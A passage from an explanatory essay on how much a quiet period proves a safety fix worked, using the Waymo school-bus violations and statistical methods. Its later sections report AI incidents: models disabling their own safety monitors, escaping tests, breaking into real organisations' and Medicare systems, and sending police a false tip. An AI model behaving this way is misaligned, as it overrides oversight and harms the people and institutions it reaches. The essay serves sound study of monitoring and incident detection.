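$$\alpha E + (1-\alpha)x, \qquad \alpha=\frac{E}{E+V}$$

If all similar sites are equally dangerous, as in the junction example, $V$ is zero and a site's own record adds nothing. If they differ greatly, $V$ is large and the site's own record gets most of the weight. The method is called "empirical Bayes" because its prior comes from other sites' accidents instead of somebody's opinion.

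*Data-Driven Safety Training*, from Missouri's transport department, gives the example of a 2.18-mile stretch of divided highway. A model based on similar roads predicted 7.27 crashes there in three years, but nine were recorded. Combining the two figures, with a little under 70% of the weight on the model, gives an estimate of 7.81. If the department then improved the road and six crashes followed in the next three years, that would be a 33% fall from the nine recorded, but a 23% fall from the 7.81 expected without the improvement.

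The correction is often larger. *Speed cameras do reduce accidents, say researchers* (2008) reports a University of Liverpool study which found that accidents fell by 50% after speed cameras went up, but by only 19% after allowing for regression to the mean. The cameras did help, but more than half of the apparent benefit came from where the authorities put them. TransportXtra's *If we want safer roads we need higher standards in casualty data* cites a similar result from an evaluation of Britain's national camera programme, where the correction reduced the effect on fatal and serious collisions from 50% to 20%. That evaluation applied the correction to only a small subset of sites, which may not have been typical, and the two studies may share some data.

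The same error can arise when assessing a quiet period after a safety fix, because the likelihood ratio depends on the old failure rate. Suppose a system fails about once a month over the long run, but four times in the month before a fix. If the assessor uses the bad month as the old rate, a clean month afterwards favours a working fix over a useless one by 55 to 1. With the long-run rate, the ratio is only 2.7 to 1. The before-and-after formula does not correct this error if $T_0$ covers only the bad spell, or if the system was one of hundreds and attracted attention only because of its bad record.

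Hauer, Harwood and colleagues say in *Estimating safety by the empirical Bayes method* that the correction matters whenever a site's accident history is connected with the reason for estimating its safety. After a safety failure, the two are nearly always connected. The method needs a reference population, and choosing one takes judgement. In Hauer's example, the average driver in Ontario had 0.0606 accidents in 1984, the average 22-year-old had 0.0840, and the average 22-year-old man had 0.1152. If one of these young men is married, the last figure no longer fits him, and the province kept no figures for married drivers. Hauer accepts that one can always find some trait that sets a person or a junction apart from every available group.

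The difficulty is worse for a newly designed machine or an AI model, because there may be no similar systems with a long record. We then know that a rate taken from the bad spell is probably too high, but not by how much. One remedy is to measure the old rate over a different period. Transport Scotland advises that the "before" period should ideally start once the authority has decided to install a camera, because later accidents played no part in the decision, though it adds that this rarely happens in practice. Nobody should leave a dangerous fault in place just to collect better figures. But repairs often take weeks to prepare, and if the system has to stay in use meanwhile, the failures in those weeks give a fairer estimate of the old rate than the cluster that prompted the repair.

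### Other changes at the same time

After a serious failure, people usually change several things at once. A hospital that introduces a new check may also retrain its staff and send the most difficult patients elsewhere. Users who have read about the accident become more careful. A speed camera can reduce crashes on its road by slowing drivers down or by sending some of them onto other roads, where they may crash instead. Counting failures per mile or per patient corrects for a drop in use, but not for a change in the kind of use.

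*Safety effects of fixed speed cameras* (2015), a study of 223 cameras in Norway, accounts for four other possible causes of a change in crashes: regression to the mean, the long-term trend, traffic volume, and speed limit changes in the same years. After these corrections, injury crashes near the cameras were down by 22%. The effect that remains after correction can be large. Newcastle University's *Road Safety Enforcement review* (2025) attributes a 36% cut in casualties to mobile cameras in North Yorkshire and York, after correcting for regression to the mean and the trend.

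Software faults that depend on precise timing often disappear when a programmer adds logging code to record what the program is doing, because the extra code changes the timing. McKenney says that adding such code can easily make a fault less likely to appear. If a team adds logging along with a repair, the logging, rather than the repair, may be preventing the fault, and the fault may return when somebody removes the logging to speed up the program.

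If the hospital keeps the new check, the training and the restrictions all in place, it can rely on their combined effect without knowing which of them prevented a recurrence. Knowing which one did becomes important when somebody proposes to lift the restrictions, or to copy only the new check at another hospital. The effects are harder to separate when changes come one after another, as with Waymo's successive software changes meant to stop its driverless taxis from passing stopped school buses.

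A *comparison group* deals with many of these problems at once. Some vehicles or wards get the fix, similar ones do not, and investigators count failures in both groups over the same period. A mild winter or a change in the law should then affect both groups. The before-and-after formula still works, with $T_0$ as the exposure of the group without the fix. If the fix is useless and both groups have equal exposure, the chance that all $k$ failures occur in the group without the fix is $(1/2)^k$, which is about 3% for five failures.

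Withholding a safety fix to create a comparison group may get someone hurt. A compromise is possible when the fix takes time to reach everyone anyway. An operator that can update only a tenth of its fleet each week can choose the order at random and compare the updated vehicles with those still waiting. If it instead starts with the vehicles that have failed most often, which seems responsible, those vehicles will tend to improve more than the rest through regression to the mean alone. The comparison is also less useful if the two groups affect each other, for instance if difficult journeys move from the updated vehicles to the others.

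### Choosing when to announce a clean record

A company that has fixed a failure can check its figures every week and wait until they look good before talking about the fix. Whether this misleads anyone depends on what the company does after a recurrence.

Suppose a failure used to happen about once a week, and the company decides to announce success if three weeks pass after the fix without a recurrence. If the fix is useless, the chance of three weeks without a recurrence is 5%. Checking the record every day doesn't change that chance, because a record that is clean after three weeks was also clean on every earlier day.

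Three clean weeks are weaker evidence if the company restarts the clock after every recurrence, perhaps with a further small change to the system. Even if all the changes are useless, three clean weeks will eventually occur by luck. For a failure that happens at random about once a week, the average wait is 19 weeks. The company can then truthfully announce that there has been no failure since its latest fix, and a reader who does not know about the earlier attempts will take this for much stronger evidence than it is. If the company expects to make as many as five attempts, it can keep the overall chance of a false success at 5% by allowing each attempt only 1%, which means waiting 4.6 weeks each time instead of three.

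If a company reports a clean first month and then says nothing for half a year, it would be a mistake to credit it with seven clean months. Companies like to repeat good news, and if this one would have announced a longer clean record, its silence is evidence that the problem recurred.

Repeated checks also cause trouble when some failures have recurred and the company is looking for evidence that they have become rarer. Suppose it counts the failures since the fix every week, and announces an improvement as soon as there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing so few under the old rate. Each comparison is correct on its own, but if the fix is useless and the old rate was one failure a week, the chance of a false announcement within 12 weeks is about 12%, and it keeps growing as long as the checks continue.

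*Sequential tests* are designed for people who want to look as they go. Clinical trials often fix the number of looks in advance and demand stronger evidence at each, so that the chances of a false success add up to no more than 5%. Another method, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, uses the likelihood ratio and allows any number of looks. To apply it here, suppose the company wants to know whether the fix has cut the weekly failure at least tenfold, and compares a tenfold cut with no change at all. After $t$ weeks and $x$ recurrences the ratio is

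$$0.1^x\,e^{0.9t}$$

The company announces success if the ratio reaches 20, and accepts that the fix has failed if the ratio drops to 1/20. With no recurrences, it can announce success after 3.3 weeks, slightly later than under the simple three-week rule. Each recurrence divides the ratio by ten, and a single one postpones the earliest announcement to 5.9 weeks after the fix. Two recurrences within the first 12 days are enough to conclude that the fix has failed. The calculation does not restart after a recurrence, so it still includes the weeks in which recurrences happened.

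If the fix did nothing, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the company checks. The average value of the ratio under a useless fix is always 1, and if the ratio reached 20 more than one time in 20, stopping at that point would give an average above 1. The 1-in-20 limit accounts only for repeated checks. If the company took its old rate from an unusually bad month, the ratio will reach 20 too often even when the fix is useless.

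## Which situations the quiet period exercised

The formulas so far count every trial equally, but a long record may contain hardly any of the situations in which the old system failed.

### The failure rate as a sum

Let $q_i$ be the share of trials that take place in situation $i$, and let $f_i$ be the chance that the system fails there. The overall failure rate is

$$p=q_1f_1+q_2f_2+q_3f_3+\dots=\sum_i q_i f_i$$

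For the car with the faulty sensor, in a month when a third of mornings are freezing, $p=\frac13\times\frac12+\frac23\times 0=\frac16$. A new sensor that works reduces the $\frac12$, the chance of a failure on a freezing morning, and will still help next winter. Mild weather also lowers $p$, by reducing the $\frac13$, but only until freezing mornings return.

Suppose the system has gone through $n_1$ trials in situation 1, $n_2$ in situation 2, and so on. The chance that all of them were clean is

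$$(1-f_1)^{n_1}(1-f_2)^{n_2}(1-f_3)^{n_3}\cdots$$

If situation 1 never arose, $n_1$ is zero and its factor equals 1, whatever the value of $f_1$. The clean trials elsewhere therefore leave the assessor's view of $f_1$ exactly where it was. (The exception is when there is reason to think that one weakness causes failures in several situations, because success in one is then some evidence about the others.)

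If a record of 1,000 clean trials includes 50 triggering situations, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the overall failure rate and 6% on the failure rate when the trigger is present. The overall bound is 5% of the 6% bound, so it holds as long as triggering situations stay at 5% of use. If they rise to 20%, the overall failure rate could be as high as 1.2%. Anyone judging whether the fix works needs the 6% bound, where the $n$ in $3/n$ counts only triggering situations, because the fix was only supposed to change what happens in those situations.

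John Musa, a software engineer at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, gave the name *operational profile* to a list of what a system has to do in use and how often each task comes up. He wanted testers to choose their tests in the same proportions, so that the failure rate in testing would predict the failure rate in use. The prediction goes wrong if the profile later changes or if the list is too coarse. For example, if a car fails only when its software classifies it as blocking a school bus, the list should separate those encounters from other encounters with a school bus ahead.

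### One trial in a thousand

Suppose a system has completed 10,000 trials since a fix without a failure. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000. Now suppose that future use will include a situation that never arose in those trials and that will make up 0.1% of the total. The record does not rule out that the system fails every time in that situation, so the worst case is

$$0.999\times\frac{3}{10{,}000}+0.001\times 1\approx\frac{1.3}{1{,}000}$$

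That is more than four times the original bound. Over a million uses it allows about 1,300 failures instead of 300.

More trials of the same kind barely help. Another 90,000 clean ones would reduce the first term to 3 in 100,000, but the total would still be just over 1 in 1,000. Thirty clean trials in the missing situation would help much more, lowering the bound on its $f_i$ from 100% to about 10% and the total to about 0.4 in 1,000.

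An operator can notice this problem without waiting for a failure. If the situation had made up 0.1% of past use, it should have come up about ten times in 10,000 trials, and the chance of never meeting it would be about 1 in 22,000. Its absence shows that the record came from a different kind of use, perhaps a test track or the summer months. The operator can make this comparison for every situation it expects to meet.

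### Why Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children when its red lights are flashing and it has extended its stop arm, a hinged sign on its side. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, repeatedly had trouble following this rule in 2025.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report from Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street there on 22 September and stopped beside a school bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued down the road past the extended stop arm.

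Other cases soon came to light. Atlanta's public schools had reported six since May, the latest on 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Austin's school district, which has cameras on all its buses, released video of 19. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates them between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November.

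Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that it had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. This caused no known problems until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After that, when a car had correctly stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way.

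Waymo's engineers found the defect in October, and the company installed an update across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The update also included other improvements to how the cars behave near school buses. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update.

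Evidence from the start suggested that the defect was not the only cause. The recall report attributes 12 citations to the defect, which leaves out at least seven of Austin's 19 violations. Atlanta's count goes back to May, three months before the software release that Waymo blamed. The engineers also found the defect while looking into an increase in such events, which implies that some had happened before.

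### The violations continued

Austin's district complained on 20 November that the update was not working. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's lawyer, who wrote that five violations had occurred after Waymo told the district in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place. But these five were among the 19 that the cameras had recorded by 14 November, and Waymo did not finish installing the update until the 17th, so some or all of the five cars may still have been running the old software. The violations are therefore poor evidence about the update, though they are good evidence that Waymo's letter was premature.

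The later cases do not have this excuse. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* reports one on 1 December, when the bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute. By mid-January the total for the school year was 24. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* gives the latest dates as 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. (13 December was a Saturday, so that date is probably slightly wrong.)

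According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account of the January case, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children at about 7:55 a.m. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a human assistant in Novi, Michigan, a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. After another car passed, the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Of the six vehicles that passed the bus, five had no connection to Waymo.

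This was a recurrence with a different cause. In the defect that Waymo described in the recall, the car stopped for the bus and then prioritized getting out of its way. On 12 January the car stopped, requested help and received the wrong answer. In the sum, these are two situations with separate chances of failure, and the November update could have reduced the first chance to zero without affecting the second. Waymo's cars would then still have passed school buses even though the update had removed the cause it targeted.

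The NTSB also lists an incident on 14 January. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports one more on 25 March, the latest in Austin with a public date. That makes seven dated violations in Austin after the rollout. Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports that Atlanta's total had meanwhile risen from six to nine. Atlanta may have found some of the extra three late.

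### Whose count?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall solved the problem. The agency wrote that "a majority" of the incidents found during its first investigation had occurred after 17 November 2025. But the Austin and Atlanta school districts together recorded 25 violations before that date and about ten that were known or likely to have occurred after it.

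The Reuters story *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, published in The Straits Times, adds to the confusion by putting NHTSA's "most" next to a count of 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. All 25 happened before Waymo finished installing the update, so they cannot be the incidents NHTSA meant.

The most likely explanation is that NHTSA has counted cases that the districts have not. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the regulator's filing, reports that the filing's table lists eight citations from Austin but keeps the number of reports from Waymo and the total confidential. Austin has seven dated violations after the rollout, so the eight citations might all come from that period, but the filing does not confirm this. If the rest of NHTSA's cases come from Waymo's own reports,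 most of its total could postdate the fix even though most of the districts' cases do not.

A majority of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it reduced the rate, because the later period was much longer. Austin had about 60 school days between the start of term and the end of the rollout, and about 165 between then and the recall query. If the cars had kept passing buses at the old rate, about 73% of the incidents since August 2025 would have come after the update. But "a majority" could also mean 51%, in which case the rate would have fallen by more than half. The numbers are confidential, so nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can tell what the actual share was.

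NHTSA's statement shows that the update did not end the problem, but the regulator has not concluded that the update was inadequate. It opened the query partly to find out what caused the later incidents.

### No citations since March

Waymo answered the query by saying that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". Reuters reported this on 9 November, seven and a half months after 25 March. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA gave for the fleet in October 2025, Waymo's cars would have driven more than 60 million miles in that time. Neither figure is the right measure of exposure, because few of those miles took a car past a stopped school bus, and almost none did in July.

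School days are a better unit, and about 95 remain after excluding weekends, holidays and the summer break from late May to mid-August. The table compares them with the earlier violations in Austin. The day counts are approximate, and the last column assumes that violations occur independently at a steady rate.

| Period | Dated violations in Austin | School days | Chance of none in 95 more school days at that rate |
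|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 14 November 2025 | 19 | 60 | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| 18 November to 14 January | 6 | 25 | about 1 in 8 billion |
| 15 January to 25 March 2026 | 1 | 45 | 12% |

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars passed a stopped Austin bus about once every three school days. At that rate, they would have received about 30 citations between late March and November, so luck cannot explain why there were none. The quiet is surprising even at the lower rate for the whole period after the rollout, which was seven violations in about 70 school days. The before-and-after formula, which allows for the uncertainty in a rate estimated from only seven events, gives such a quiet period a chance of about 1 in 400.

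If Waymo's statement is accurate, something improved a great deal. The upper bound on the remaining citation rate is 3/95, or about one citation every 32 school days. That is a tenth of the autumn rate, but it would still allow five or six citations per school year in Austin alone.

The November update is much harder to credit. In the 25 school days after Waymo finished installing it, there were six violations, when the old rate would have produced about eight. Even if the update had made no difference, there would have been six or fewer about a third of the time. The large drop seems to have come after mid-January. That dividing line was chosen after looking at the dates, which exaggerates the contrast, and the last row includes only the one violation that reached the news, so there may have been others. Still, the timing suggests that most of the improvement came from something later than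 the update.

Several changes could explain the quiet period. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing early in 2026 that the company was examining each school bus incident and had already put some further fixes into its software, according to The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026). Waymo was also working with the Austin district to record how different buses' lights look in different conditions. It may have retrained its remote assistants or changed the question they receive. Each of these would affect the number of citations in a different way, and a count of citations cannot separate their effects.

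The last row of the table also limits how much evidence the period since March adds. At the rate of one violation in 45 school days, another 95 school days would pass without a violation about 12% of the time. Most of the evidence for an improvement therefore comes from the contrast with autumn and early winter, and there is little sign of *further* improvement since March.

### Did the cars simply meet fewer buses?

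Citations could also drop because the $q_i$ changed. For example, Waymo might have kept its cars away from school buses instead of making them stop for the buses.

The public record offers little support for the idea that Waymo's cars encountered fewer school buses during the quiet period. The school district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m., but Waymo refused. By January, it had expanded its Austin service area to 140 square miles. A larger area and unchanged hours should mean more encounters with buses, which would make the later lack of incidents stronger evidence that the fix worked.

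In a 2026 recall over cars that could enter closed freeway construction zones, NHTSA noted that Waymo had limited freeway driving until it had a remedy. This would not have reduced encounters with stopped school buses, because buses do not pick up children on freeways. If anything, it moved driving onto the streets where buses stop.

Smaller changes are harder to rule out. Waymo could have programmed its cars to avoid streets with bus stops at certain times, without announcing it. That would be a legitimate fix, since changing where the cars go can protect children as well as changing how they drive. But the clean record would then not show how a car behaves when it meets a bus, and the problem could return if route planning changed. Other people may have adapted too. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools urged their bus drivers to take extra care whenever they saw a Waymo near a stop.

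Settling most of this would require knowing how many times a Waymo car met a bus with its stop arm out each month in each city. Waymo said in January that its cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. Even monthly city-level counts would be too coarse on their own, because the unrepaired cars handled most encounters correctly. A fair test of the November update would count only the encounters in which the old software would have classified the car as being in the way. Waymo could estimate that number by running the old software on recordings of later encounters.

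### Why 98% of drivers seem to learn

Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the Austin district's police, accepted that 24 violations were a small part of the more than 7,000 his department had issued. But he pointed out in the Fox 7 Austin report that about 98% of the people who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second. He implied that Waymo's software, unlike human drivers, does not learn from a ticket.

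The 98% would be about the same if no driver had learned anything from a ticket. A driver ticketed at a random point in the semester has, on average, half a semester left in which to get another. If this driver passes a stopped school bus about once every 12 years and ignores tickets, the chance of a second ticket in that time is only about 2%. Tickets may well make people more careful, but nearly any driver can be expected to have a clean half-semester anyway, so one is very weak evidence that the ticket worked, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.02.

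The same statistic would have looked good before Waymo changed anything. Suppose the company had 200 cars in Austin and the autumn's 19 violations were spread randomly among them. About 95% of the cars with a violation would then have had no second one by mid-November, even though all of them were running the unrepaired software.

Pickford was right to count Waymo as a single driver, since the same software controls every car. But hundreds of cars meet far more school buses than one commuter does, so comparing the two by number of repeat citations makes Waymo look worse. A fair comparison needs violations per encounter. The exposure that made the fleet look impossible to fix in December also makes its later quiet period informative, since one commuter would need decades to produce an equally informative record.

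### Whether the cars should have stayed on the road

Waymo argued for continuing on the grounds that it had corrected the problem. According to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025), the company said its November updates had made its cars perform better than human drivers around school buses. It also stressed that no collision had occurred in these incidents and that its cars had twelve times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did.

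Some of this deserves weight. A citation does not mean that anyone was hurt, and Waymo says its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. Human drivers are also a low standard. Blad cites a survey-based estimate of 42 million illegal passes a year in the United States, and the five other vehicles in the NTSB's account show how common the offence is. But the claim to be better than human drivers near school buses depends on rates per encounter, which Waymo's statements do not give.

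The figure for pedestrian injuries covers all the driving that Waymo's cars do, and school buses are a tiny part of that, so it does not show how the cars behave around school buses. A system can have an excellent overall record and still behave badly in one rare situation, because a large $f_i$ adds little to the sum when $q_i$ is small.

The district wanted the cars off the road during school runs until, in its lawyer's words, Waymo could "guarantee its vehicles will comply with the law". Taken literally, that requires proof that the failure cannot recur, which no record can provide. But the request was a sensible precaution, because keeping cars away from school buses reduces the relevant $q_i$ to nearly zero at once, even if nobody has found the cause of the failures. The restriction would have been a real burden, since the hours requested add up to more than eight a day. Missy Cummings,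 a robotics professor at George Mason University, told The Verge that about 90 minutes a day would have been enough.

Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, was harsher. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he builds on the idea of an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which a system's designers intend it to operate. If a car cannot yet handle a situation, the operator can exclude it from the domain and keep the car away from it, which removes that situation's term from the sum. Koopman wrote of Waymo's confidence in its statistics, "They say they like the odds, but it is not their gamble to make." He thinks Waymo put operations ahead of safety by continuing to drive while the violations went on week after week.

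In a reply to a reader, Koopman adds that it will take years to learn how safe robotaxis are overall, and that until then society will judge them incident by incident. He concedes that this is not the best policy in purely utilitarian terms. Judging by incidents is also a weak measure of safety, because a larger fleet will always produce more of them. But for a clear traffic rule that protects children, individual incidents can reveal a bad $f_i$ long before it shows up in the overall injury rate.

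In mid-January, the district and Koopman had the better argument. Waymo had said the problem was solved, but six more violations followed in about 25 school days, and at least one had a cause the update did not address. By November 2026, the case for a suspension was much weaker, if the absence of citations reflects how the cars behave.

Suspending Waymo's cars during school runs would also have kept anyone from learning whether they had become any better at stopping. There would have been no citations, but the district would have faced the same uncertainty when the cars returned. In early December, the district did offer a way around this by lending Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two of the company's cars, as described in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Two or three more violations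 followed on the road soon afterwards, so either the test did not include the situations in which the cars still failed, or Waymo had not yet corrected the problems it found.

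## Whether a recurrence would have been seen and counted

Waymo's record since March consists of citations, and a car that passes a stopped school bus gets one only if a camera or a police officer catches it. Every clean record has this weakness to some degree. A lack of recorded failures is weaker evidence that a fix worked when failures are less likely to be detected.

### What missed failures do to the bound

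Call the detection probability $d$. A trial adds a failure to the record only if the system fails, with probability $p$, and somebody notices, with probability $d$. The chance of $n$ trials in a row with nothing recorded is therefore $(1-dp)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $dp\approx 3/n$, so the upper bound is

$$p\approx\frac{3}{dn}$$

After 1,000 clean sessions, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% if the monitor catches every failure, 0.6% if it catches half and 3% if it catches a tenth. If nobody knows the fraction it catches, $d$, that fraction could be close to zero, and the record then gives no bound, however many sessions it covers.

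A failure is usually recorded only if somebody reviews the session, the monitor flags it, and a person accepts the flag. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes problems at more than one of these steps. Except for some high-risk tests, the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact. When automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms.

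These probabilities multiply. If a company reviews 20% of its sessions, its monitor flags 80% of the failures in them, and reviewers uphold 75% of those flags, $d$ is 12%. A thousand clean sessions then provide as much evidence as 120 fully observed ones. Even a perfect monitor would only raise $d$ to 15%, so this company should start by reviewing more sessions.

### Measuring the detection probability

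One way to measure $d$ is to plant known failures and see how many the monitor catches. If it catches all 20 of 20, $d$ is probably at least 86%, by the same calculation that gives the upper bound after 20 clean trials. If it catches ten, the best estimate is 50%, but $d$ could be as low as 30% at the same confidence level. For 1,000 clean sessions, a cautious assessor would then use a bound of 1% instead of 0.6%. Each of the two steps has a 5% chance of error, so the confidence in the result is at least 90%, not 95%. The method's weakness is that testers plant the failures they can think of, which are often the ones the monitor's designers also thought of.

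Comparing two independent detectors gives an estimate of how many failures both missed, without planting any. Suppose an automated monitor finds 30 failures and staff report 20, of which 12 are the same. The monitor caught 12 of the 20 that staff reported, so its detection probability is about 60%. Staff caught 12 of the monitor's 30, so theirs is about 40%. Both therefore miss about $0.4\times0.6=24\%$ of failures, which suggests about 50 failures in all, 12 of them undetected.

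If both detectors catch the obvious failures and miss the subtle ones, their detections will overlap a great deal and the estimate of $d$ will be too high. The problem is more serious when the failure affects the detector. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed cases in which models interfered with their own monitoring. In those cases, detection was not independent of the failure. A quiet period also has no recorded recurrences to compare, so the assessor has to use failures from before the fix, or similar but milder ones, and hope that the fix has not changed how a failure looks in the logs.

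Later searches of the logs are a third check. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. The review covered 141,006 sessions and found three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. But it missed a set of sessions. Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that the company identified these in August and found a fourth incident among them, from January. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a wider search covered about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer review.

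The first review found three of the four incidents now known, so the best estimate of its detection probability is 75%. The true figure could be lower, because the later search may have missed some incidents too. The monitoring in place when the incidents happened seems to have caught none of the four. If Anthropic had announced in June that no Claude model had ever broken into a real system during a test, it would have been relying on that monitoring.

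### Failures that come to light months later

Detection also takes time. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police website had marked the tip as spam, and *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic contacted them.

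In mid-September, Anthropic could honestly have said that it knew of no case in which Claude had given the police false information, although the failure had happened two months earlier. The police could have said the same until 7 October.

The delay was similar in Australia. On 18 June, US time, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing old training and evaluation runs, and emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The agency took almost 36 hours to notice the email.

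In July, OpenAI could sincerely have said that it knew of no intrusion into a government health system by one of its agents. From 12 August, the same statement would have been false, but Services Australia could still sincerely have told the public in early September that it knew of no such breach.

Delay affects the most recent part of a quiet period most, because failures from last week have had the least time to come to light. Suppose the delay between a failure and its discovery varies at random around an average of $\mu$ days, with a chance of $1-e^{-s/\mu}$ that somebody has discovered a failure by the time it is $s$ days old. A quiet period of $T$ days is then worth only

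$$T-\mu\left(1-e^{-T/\mu}\right)$$

fully observed days. With an average delay of 60 days, the effect is large:

| Quiet period | Fully observed days it is worth | Upper bound ignoring delay | Upper bound allowing for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6 | one failure in 10 days | one in 2 days |
| 90 days | 43 | one in 30 days | one in 14 days |
| 180 days | 123 | one in 60 days | one in 41 days |
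| 365 days | 305 | one in 122 days | one in 102 days |

A clean first month is almost worthless as evidence here, while a clean year loses only about a sixth of its value. The average delay before discovery is hard to estimate because only failures already discovered have a known delay. The slowest discoveries are therefore missing, and the average comes out too short. More failures may still be found in OpenAI's case, because the company is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

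Disclosure deadlines address only part of the delay. Asianet Newsable reports that in September OpenAI committed to publishing incidents within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a minor investigation, with more time for complex cases. Such a deadline could have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record of the Medicare breach and its email to Australia, but not the weeks before that, when nobody at the company knew about the breach.

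For the public, $d$ also includes the chance that a developer discloses what it has found. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Developers would help outsiders a good deal by dating their statements and making clear whether they looked for a recurrence and found none or just have not heard of one.

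### Declaring an outbreak over

Epidemiologists have a similar problem at the end of an outbreak, when no new patients are appearing but there may still be an undetected case. The World Health Organization declares an Ebola outbreak over if no new case appears in the 42 days after the last patient died or tested negative for the virus. That is twice the longest incubation period, which the organisation puts at 21 days. Anyone infected by the last known patient should fall ill in the first 21 days. If someone's illness was missed, the second 21 days give that person's contacts time to fall ill too.

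Heightened surveillance follows for another 90 days, and a case in Liberia showed why it is needed. The organisation declared the country's outbreak over on 9 May 2015, but at the end of June a swab from the body of a 17-year-old boy tested positive. The virus can persist in some survivors for months, and researchers traced several later clusters to them. The 42-day rule does not account for transmission from these survivors, but the continued testing detected the recurrence.

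The less likely a recurrence is to be detected, the longer the wait needed to be confident that a fix worked. Thompson, Morgan and Jalava (2019), in *Rigorous surveillance is necessary for high confidence in end-of-outbreak declarations*, modelled a simple Ebola outbreak and found that 42 days without a case gave 95% confidence that the outbreak was over if surveillance picked up 79% of cases. If it picked up only 40%, reaching the same confidence took 62 days. Most safety fixes lack anything like an incubation period, so there is no date by which a surviving fault must have caused a recurrence.

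Vets use a more general calculation to show that a country's livestock is free of a disease. Martin, Cameron and Greiner set it out in *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (2007). Let $\pi$ be the probability, before any testing, that the disease is present, and let $S$ be the sensitivity of the surveillance, the chance that it would find at least one infected animal if the disease were present at some stated minimum level. A disease-free country always passes, and an infected one passes with probability $1-S$. If surveillance finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

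$$P(\text{free})=\frac{1-\pi}{(1-\pi)+\pi(1-S)}=\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi S}$$

Suppose the disease would infect at least 1% of cattle if it were present, and inspectors test 300 animals with a test that detects half of all infections. If the disease is present, each test has a 0.5% chance of finding it, so $S=1-0.995^{300}$, or about 78%. If there was a 50% chance beforehand that the disease was present, 300 negative tests raise the probability that it is absent to 82%. With a test that never missed an infection, that probability would be 95%.

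The method also accounts for the possibility that the disease returns. If there is a 2% chance each year that someone imports an infected animal, the probability of freedom from the disease falls from 82% to 80% before the next round of tests. A second clean round then raises it to 95%. Further rounds would raise it to at most a little over 99%, because the yearly risk of reintroduction remains. A software update can similarly reintroduce an old fault, so confidence in a fix should drop a little with each update and recover as well-monitored use accumulates without a recurrence.

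### Failures too minor to count

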